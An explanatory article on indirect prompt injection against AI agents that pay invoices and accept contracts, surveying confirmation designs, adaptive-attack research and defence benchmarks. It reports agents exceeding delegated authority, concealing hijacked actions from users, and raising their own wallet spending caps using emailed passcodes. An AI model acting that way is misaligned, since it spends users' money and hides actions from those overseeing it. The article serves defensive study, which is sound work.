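# Prompt injection against AI agents that act, and independent confirmation of payments and legal commitments

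## Agents that act, and the step at which a person confirms

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that it uses to carry out tasks for a user. Unlike a chatbot, which can only answer, an agent can open a mailbox, fill in a form, move money or accept a contract. Much of what it reads while working comes from people the user has never met, some of whom have an interest in what it does next. In an indirect prompt injection attack, somebody with no authority over the agent places instructions in an email, a web page or a document, and the agent reads them and does something its user did not ask for. Companies that build agents use several defences at once. A common one is to stop the agent before an important step and let a person accept or refuse it. How well this protects the user depends a good deal on who writes the text that the person reads.

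### The loop

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but most descriptions share a pattern. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent that plans a step, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from the user.

In an invented example, the office manager of a small firm asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros and accept a 12-month renewal of the supplier's contract. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the invoice and the renewal offer, then fills in the payment and the acceptance form. Each step is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details it needs. The payment call might name the tool "pay" and give a payee, an account and an amount.

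The model produces only text, including tool calls in a fixed format, and other software has to act on it. Google's *Computer use*, a manual for developers whose agents operate a browser, a phone or a desktop, describes this as a cycle. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model sends back a suggested action, such as a click at a certain point. The application carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a similar division of work, in which the application controls the session and the permissions and executes what the model requests. Because ordinary software carries out each action, it can first check the request, block it, or hold it until someone agrees.

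Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model works, such as a rule never to submit expenses without asking. The environment includes the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach. In the invoice case, the mailbox and the link to the bank are tools, and a rule to ask before paying would belong to the harness. The user supplies the task and, in some products, the permissions. Anthropic's products let a user choose, for each kind of action, whether the agent may always take it, needs approval, or may not take it at all. Even with a well-trained model, an attacker can get through if the harness has gaps or a tool allows too much.

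Now suppose something the agent reads during the errand comes from an attacker. The agent works through its steps as before, but at the end it prepares something different from what the manager wanted.

| Detail | What the manager asked for | What the agent prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4,200 euros | 4,200 euros |
| Account | The supplier's account | Another account |
| Contract term | 12 months | 36 months |

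The agent used the access that the manager had given it, so nobody had to break into the bank or steal a password. The attack worked because language models do not reliably separate text they should obey from text they should only read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows two terms from older security work. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is whatever the agent read, and the sinks are the payment and the acceptance form. The firm can hardly close off the source, since the agent must read invoices to pay them, so it has to guard the sinks instead.

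### Consequential steps

Most of what agents do is harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Only 0.8% of the actions, roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

The 0.8% figure is only limited reassurance. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and an agent that edits the same file repeatedly adds many harmless calls to the total. An agent that pays a firm's bills would presumably reach irreversible steps far more often. Still, the figure suggests that a system that asks a person to confirm only irreversible steps would not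 have to ask all the time.

Agents can get such steps wrong with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser, before its release. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have fixed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the error rate is now less useful than the practice of sorting errors by how severe they are and how easily they can be reversed.

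OpenAI ranked actions by the harm they could do and by how easily someone could reverse that harm, and later schemes use much the same two measures. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lets them carry out low-risk, reversible actions automatically but requires explicit confirmation for any action that is high-risk or irreversible, or that commits the user to something in the real world. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It is hard to decide which actions need confirmation, because people start to click "approve" by reflex when asked too often, but asking too rarely lets irreversible mistakes through.

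Google gives developers a more concrete list of built-in policies. These block payments and retail checkouts or require confirmation for them, and they keep the model from accepting terms of service or binding contracts on its own. Other policies cover outgoing emails, new accounts, and changes to health, financial or government records. Developers can switch off some of these policies.

In financial and legal work, the consequential steps are making payments, adding payees, signing documents, accepting terms, and filing with an authority. Adding a payee moves no money, but it makes later payments to that payee look routine. A tool's name does not always show what is at stake, since an email agreeing to a renewal may commit the firm just as a signature would.

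How easily a mistake can be undone determines when the agent's work has to be checked. If a mistake is easy to undo, the manager can review the work at the end of the day. Payments and contracts have to be checked before the agent acts, because money sent to a stranger's account may never come back, and a supplier with a signed 36-month renewal has little reason to cancel it.

### The confirmation step

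A confirmation step requires an approver to accept an action before the software carries it out. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one as a built-in feature and recommends it specifically as a safeguard against prompt injection. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, a developer can turn it on for chosen functions. When the agent decides to call one of them, the user chooses "confirm" or "deny", and the function runs only if the user confirms.

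An agent can pause for confirmation early or late. In Google's sample instructions for developers, the agent goes to the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and stops before the final "Send" button, so a person can check every detail. Plan Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead shows the user the whole plan for approval at the start, which avoids dozens of separate prompts. With payments, however, a manager may approve a plan to pay an invoice and accept a renewal before the agent has opened the invoice, and so agree to an account number that nobody has seen yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found 15 production systems that ask for approval during a run, most of them for single commands or calls.

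It also matters whether the model or the developer decides when the agent must pause. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before it finalised an action that affects the outside world. In OpenAI's tests on 607 tasks from 20 risky categories, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for a question, and the company estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. That is a good result for honest mistakes, but an agent that follows an attacker's instructions may also skip the question. With the AWS feature, the developer decides in advance which functions require confirmation.

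A person or a second language model can approve an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared commercial agents with the research literature and found that the products rely heavily on the user for approval. Often the only alternative is a second model that reviews the actions, and users may have little or no control over it.

Practice on payments is changing quickly. Operator was supposed to refuse all banking transactions when OpenAI released it in January 2025. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet for agents, first for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never gets the user's actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses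 a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that approval of every purchase will not last and should not, because an agent that needs it is just a faster checkout button. Users would instead approve the instruction, by signing a mandate that sets out their priorities, acceptable trade-offs and the conditions under which the agent must come back and ask. This seems reasonable for groceries. The invoice case is harder for Wagman's view, because the manager's instruction was fine and the problem shows only in the transaction. A mandate would catch the problem only if it already named the supplier's account and the 12-month term, and if software other than the agent compared the mandate with the transaction.

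### Three forms of confirmation

When the agent in the invoice case gets to the final button, somebody or something has to ask the manager to confirm. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compare ways of doing this according to which parts of the exchange the agent can reach.

The simplest way to get confirmation is for the agent to ask in its own chat. Operator did this when it drafted an email, told the user so, and asked whether to send it. The agent writes the question and can also write in the conversation where the answer arrives. In the invoice case, the agent might tell the manager that the payment of 4,200 euros and the contract renewal are ready, and ask permission to go ahead. That message would be true, but it would leave out the account and the contract term. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) sensibly advises users to check carefully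 that an action looks right whenever an agent asks them to confirm it, but the manager cannot check an account number that the question does not mention. The answer is also open to abuse because, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, anyone who can speak in the channel can reply "yes".

A firm can send the approval request to another device, such as the manager's phone, where it appears as a card with a button that the agent cannot press. If the agent still writes the text, this is an agent-written card (Kodathala and colleagues call it a "narrated card"). Such a card meets only half of the strict definition of out-of-band confirmation, which requires a channel that the agent can neither write to nor answer on. The manager's click is genuine, but the card can contain the same incomplete sentence as the chat. A fingerprint scan does not help, because it confirms who approved the request,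 not whether the text was accurate.

The text of an independent card is generated from the exact tool call by separate software, out of the agent's reach. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, this software is a gateway on its own host, and every consequential call has to pass through it. The gateway converts the agent's call to a standard form, stores it and generates the card from the stored call. Any explanation the agent adds appears in a box labelled as untrusted. The manager approves on the phone, which signs a digest of the tool call, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if any detail changed. The gateway then executes only the stored call.

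That last part is called binding, the guarantee that an approval is valid only for the exact action shown. A system can have binding without the independent text, or the reverse. In the comparison by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway holds the agent to the approved call even when the agent wrote the card. In the invoice example, such a system would pay 4,200 euros into the wrong account, because the manager approved that call without seeing the account number.

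An independent card would show the manager the account about to receive the money and a term of 36 months. The term ought to stand out, because the manager asked for 12. The account number is harder to check. It correctly shows where the money will go, but the manager has to know the supplier's real account, or look it up, to notice that anything is wrong.

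## How text an agent reads can change what it does

The agent in the invoice example prepared the wrong payment and contract because its model could not reliably tell the manager's request from a stranger's text. This weakness comes from how language models receive text.

### One sequence of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next one. When the manager's agent fills in the payment, that sequence holds the developer's rules, the manager's request, the agent's own earlier steps, and the text of every email and document it has opened. Software labels each part by source, for example "user" for the manager's request and "tool" for the emails, and developers train models to follow user text and treat tool text as information. But the labels are also tokens, and nothing enforces the distinction the way an operating system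 enforces limits on which files a program can open. The model can still act on a sentence in an email as if the manager had written it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models keep track of these labels. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to predict a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Since only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The classifier still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, because the models were relying mainly on how the text sounded.

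This confusion also predicted what agents did. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted request registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Ye and colleagues examined the internal workings of only four models, all of moderate size, and larger ones may distinguish better between sources of text. They also found that the later a passage appeared, the less it registered as a developer's rule, even when they added more labels. A rule to ask before paying may therefore have less effect at the end of a long list of rules.

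A model can resist an injection by identifying the text as coming from outside, or by recognising a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks. That would explain why some do well on published tests but much worse against people who keep trying new wording.

### The usual formal description

Researchers usually describe an agent as a policy, π, which gives each possible next action a probability that depends on everything that has happened so far. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use, the agent draws its action at step t as follows:

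aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), where Hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the user's request, each a is an earlier action, and each o is an observation, meaning what the action returned, such as the text of an email. The formula leaves out the developer's rules because they stay the same from step to step.

The attacker cannot change q or π, but can change an observation oᵢ by writing something that the agent will later open. The agent then chooses every later action based on an altered history. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines success by the set of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal, which we call W here. The attack succeeds when the agent chooses an action aₜ in W at some step t > i and the software executes it.

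For the invoice, W contains every payment call that names the attacker's account. For the renewal, it contains every acceptance form with a 36-month term. The definition requires that the agent choose an action in W and that the action be executed, so a defence can target either step. Training is meant to lower the probability that π gives to the actions in W. A confirmation step is meant to prevent execution without changing that probability.

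Since the history only grows, an injected sentence stays in it, and the model processes it again before every later action. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested undefended agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. In tasks with four rounds of tool calls, attacks succeeded about 61% of the time when the injected text arrived in the first round and 6% when it arrived in the third. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. Still, when an agent opens the mailbox first and pays last, an attacker's text can influence it over many steps before the payment.

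He and colleagues distinguish attacks that make an agent use an extra tool from attacks that change the details of a call it was going to make anyway. The manager's agent was already going to make a payment and accept a renewal, and the attack changed only the account and the term. Limiting the agent to the tools it needed would not have helped, because it needed both the payment and renewal tools.

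An injection can work even if everything the agent then tells the user is true. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a product's provider add text to the material that an assistant read about the product. The facts about the product stayed the same and the user made the final choice, but the added text steered the assistant's recommendations and arguments. Users chose the product more often in all 18 combinations tested, with average gains in the three environments ranging from 34 to 77 percentage points. Language models played the users, so the effect on people is unknown. Text in a supplier's renewal offer could steer the manager's agent in the same way. The supplier's right to publish the offer doesn't give it authority over the agent.

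### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate texts that contained instructions, and the model followed the instructions instead of translating them. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" and compared it to SQL injection, a well-known website vulnerability, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022).

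Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website lets people search for a supplier by name and pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. Somebody who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps delete records. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the command first and leaves a gap for the name. The database then treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

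Willison hoped for a similar arrangement in language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another, but did not know whether anyone could build it. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to reliably beat prompt injection. In an April 2023 update, he called the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the time.

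Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could plant instructions in web pages or emails for somebody else's application to retrieve. Most people had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. The researchers called the method indirect prompt injection and compared processing the retrieved text to running a stranger's program. Their attacks worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, but they did not measure how often.

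The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against the SQL comparison. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which parts are data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He recommends making attacks less likely and less harmful, mainly with ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool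 where the remaining risk is too high.

SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that the same will happen with prompt injection as companies build language models into most of their applications.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, are more willing to group prompt injection with SQL injection, but they reach much the same practical conclusion. Programmers got further against SQL injection by fixing the structure of commands in advance than by trying to recognise malicious input. This relies on SQL's grammar, and because natural language has no such grammar, Narisetty and colleagues want to separate control from data outside the model. They cite old telephone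 networks as a precedent. These sent control tones over the same channel as callers' voices, so callers could forge the tones, and the industry later moved the signals to a separate channel. Out-of-band confirmation takes its name from the same idea.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file where it should save its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and that directory held the company's billing records too. One customer named the billing file for the notes, and the operating system let the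 compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write there.

The code for saving the notes was correct when somebody wrote it. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy recommended capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The customer would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, so a customer without a token for the billing records could not make the compiler overwrite them.

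An agent with access to a firm's bank account is in a similar position, because it spends the manager's money based on text other people wrote. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here, however. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging notes in separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right token to each. A model produces a payment call from the whole sequence at once, and the call doesn't show how much of it came from the manager and how much from an email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

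David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier is allowed to do. This would be safe, but the agent could no longer pay the invoices it reads, because no supplier may take money from the firm's account. Someone with the manager's authority would have to handle the payment, for example by confirming it.

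### Messages that differ only in context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a model that always knew where its text came from would not be safe. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether that claim is true. A defence that ignores everything in outside emails would also ignore real approvals.

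Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of the situation, which cover who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. They ask the same questions about an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false answer to any of them, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed.

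The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In the invoice example, suppose an email that appears to come from the supplier gives a new account number. Either the supplier has really changed banks, or an attacker wrote the email and the agent has no way to detect this. Because the agent has the same information in both situations, it must pay the new account with the same probability, p. It pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the real supplier with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. An agent that never pays the attacker will also never pay a supplier who really has changed banks, unless it gets information that distinguishes the two situations.

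The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on how often agents face such pairs. To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant had authority to reply or made a neutral remark. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, could hardly distinguish the false claims from the neutral remarks, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the detectors received only the emails, and identifying a false claim required information about what the user had authorised.

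The researchers then asked an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3 model to summarise emails, without giving it permission to send any. It replied to 54% of the emails with a false claim and 50% of the neutral ones. The false claims made little difference, and most of the failures seem to have occurred because the agent gave too little weight to the limits of its task. A version of the model with extra training against injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85% respectively.

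A test in which the attacker could learn from its failures provides better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model and used feedback to revise them for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models, in 63% to 93% of cases. The assistant had instructions to act directly without asking the user, so these figures describe an agent without a confirmation step. Sending an email is also less serious than making a payment.

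Agents overstepped their authority even when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a permitted task with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. In another experiment, three models carried out 30% to 36% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but only 7% to 25% after they had seen a few examples of normal requests. Clear rules and a few examples removed many of the failures, which is slightly at odds with the paper's title.

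### Replies to the argument

One response is to stop relying on the model's judgment. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a small piece of ordinary software that must authorise every action. The software is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. If it blocks payments to accounts that are not on the firm's list, it does so whatever the model has read. The paper is more cautious about human approval, because people tire and attackers can swamp them with requests, and hypothesises that approval helps only behind a deterministic check. But somebody still has to write the rules and decide which inputs to trust. Narisetty and colleagues note that most such systems trust whatever the user enters, which is unsafe when a user pastes in a stranger's text.

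Other defences try to keep the useful information in outside text while preventing the text from directing the agent. Wen and colleagues have a separate worker agent read each email and pass back only values in a fixed format. A method by He and colleagues repeats the agent's step with a version of the outside text that is less able to direct it, and blocks the original tool call if it disappears or changes substantially in the repeat. Either method might stop an instruction hidden in an invoice, but both could miss a forged invoice with the wrong account number, because the number has the right format and the manager did ask the agent to pay what the invoice says. The paper by He and colleagues explicitly excludes cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine a critical detail.

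The main limit of the proof, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, is that it applies only if the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. They do not show that such a pair exists in every deployment. A reliable check removes the ambiguity. For example, a list of confirmed accounts, or a call to the supplier on a number the firm already had, would distinguish a real email about a new bank from a false one. They respond that attackers can invent an unlimited number of contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is convincing for a general email assistant but seems less so for payments, where only a few details matter and a firm can compare most of them with its records.

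The proof also applies to people. A bookkeeper who receives the same email and cannot check it can make the same two errors, and so can the manager who has to approve the payment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user as one of the remedies, but it helps only if the user knows something that the agent does not. Even an independent card would not expose the fraud if the manager checked its account number against the one in the attacker's email, because the two would match.

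## Tests in which attackers adapt to the model and its defences

The original emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment rarely succeeded against the assistant, but it failed in almost every scenario once the attacker could revise them. Many published success rates come from tests with unrevised attacks, so a low rate means little unless readers know how hard the attacker tried.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

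The usual way to test a defence is to run it against a published collection of attacks and count how many succeed. This takes little effort and makes defences easy to compare, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that it overstates safety. The attacks in a collection once worked against an older model, and developers have since had time to study or even train on them. A defence may therefore block the attacks in the collection and still be easy to break with new ones.

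An adaptive test lets the attacker know how the defence works and learn from failed attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker writes several candidates, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. The attacker can be an algorithm, another language model or a person.

Such tests can prove that a defence is breakable, but not that it is secure, because even a thousand failed attacks may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. In earlier image recognition research, variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences.

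A fixed set of attacks can still give a useful minimum estimate of how often attacks succeed. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran 169 prepared attacks on OpenClaw, a personal agent with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacks succeeded 10.7% to 29.6% of the time, depending on which of five models ran the agent. An attacker who could revise them would presumably succeed more often. The researchers then added an input filter and a check on tool calls, which together stopped every attack in the set from reaching its goal on the one model they tried. But they had tailored this defence to the set, and they warn against treating it as general protection.

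The same pattern appears with jailbreaks, in which the user, rather than a third party, tries to get around a model's rules. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises for harmful requests almost never worked on three recent Claude models, and that attacks improved by trial and error accounted for most of the successes.

### Twelve published defences

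Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, each with the method they expected to work best. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat the two jailbreak defences 96% to 100% of the time.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
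| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Has a separate detector screen the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden test task to see whether the text takes control | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero. The contrast with the results of adaptive attacks is clearest on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and banking tasks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the rate originally reported for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

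These percentages come from long searches in which the attacker could try many versions before counting a success, so they do not mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would get through. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a fraudster writing to a firm would not normally see.

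People succeeded with less help, however. Nasr and colleagues organised an online contest in which more than 500 participants attacked systems they had only limited information about. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the participants between them succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

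### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

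In each scenario, a user had given the agent a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of the outside content. In one, the agent was checking a mailbox for urgent messages. The participant, who controlled a marketing email, had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants saw the conversation so far, knew which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response before trying again.

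An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of the attack. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most scenarios a language model then judged the answer. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer. An agent's full log would usually reveal the harmful action, but it is too long and complicated for most people to check.

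Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

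These rates understate the risk for payments because they leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed, and a firm gains little from learning about a payment after the money has gone to a stranger. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5 hid about 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

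The concealment result also matters for confirmation, because a hijacked agent that can leave the attack out of its final answer can probably also leave it out of a confirmation card it writes. Kodathala and colleagues tested this directly.

Attacks often worked on models other than the one they had first beaten. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had first beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Tests that replay old attacks may therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is, because those attacks were adapted to the original target. *APort Vault* (2026) reports one such test, in which researchers collected 4,371 attempts from a paid contest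 against an AI-run bank and replayed them on 14 models.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, because real attackers seldom see the user's conversation or know which tools the agent has. But participants had only one exchange to hijack the agent, so the competition did not test what a fraudster could do by sending a firm several emails over a week.

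### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the lowest in the competition, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 39% chance in 100. At 8.5%, the chance in ten attempts is about 59%.

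The assumption of independence is doubtful, and it can be checked against figures that Anthropic has published for two older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark, so the single-attempt rate is higher than in the competition. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

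| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but badly wrong for many more, probably because p is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 competition scenarios. Suppose attempts were spread evenly and the other 24 scenarios were completely safe. The success rate per attempt in the 13 would then be about 1.4%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 76% of the time. The average over all 37 scenarios would be 27%, compared with the formula's 39%. For a particular firm, the average matters less than whether its use of the agent resembles one of the 13.

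Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found an email that works therefore has a far better than 0.5% chance of success the next time they send it. The same email sent to 100 firms that use the same agent may fail at almost all of them or succeed at many, so these are not 100 independent attempts either.

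### Newer models

Resistance has improved a good deal since the competition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers the company's pre-release tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

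Calling prompt injection solved would still overstate the results. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The results also depend heavily on the setting. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, but 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts on the graphical interface, even with safeguards.

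A very small outside test supports the improvement. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) gave two Claude models ten tasks with attacks that the researchers considered hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to someone whose address resembled a colleague's. These failures resemble the forged invoice case because the agent did the kind of thing the user had asked for, but with the wrong recipient.

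### Agents that raised their own spending limits

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, received attention in autumn 2026 for showing that agents would lift the spending caps their users had set. The researchers tested ten models with a real cryptocurrency wallet from the company Circle, which held the equivalent of $10 and had a cap of one cent a day. Raising the cap required a one-time passcode that Circle emailed to the owner. The agent had access to the owner's email, as personal agents often do. It was instructed to take orders only from the user and to treat emails as information.

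The researchers ran three experiments, with 20 runs per model in each:

| The agent's task | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three one-cent invoices | None | 9 of 10 models raised the cap in at least one run |
| Pay three one-cent invoices | Sends an email encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 raised it in at least one run |
| Summarise the inbox | Sends emails posing as the user and asking for a payment | 5 of 10 raised it and paid the attacker |

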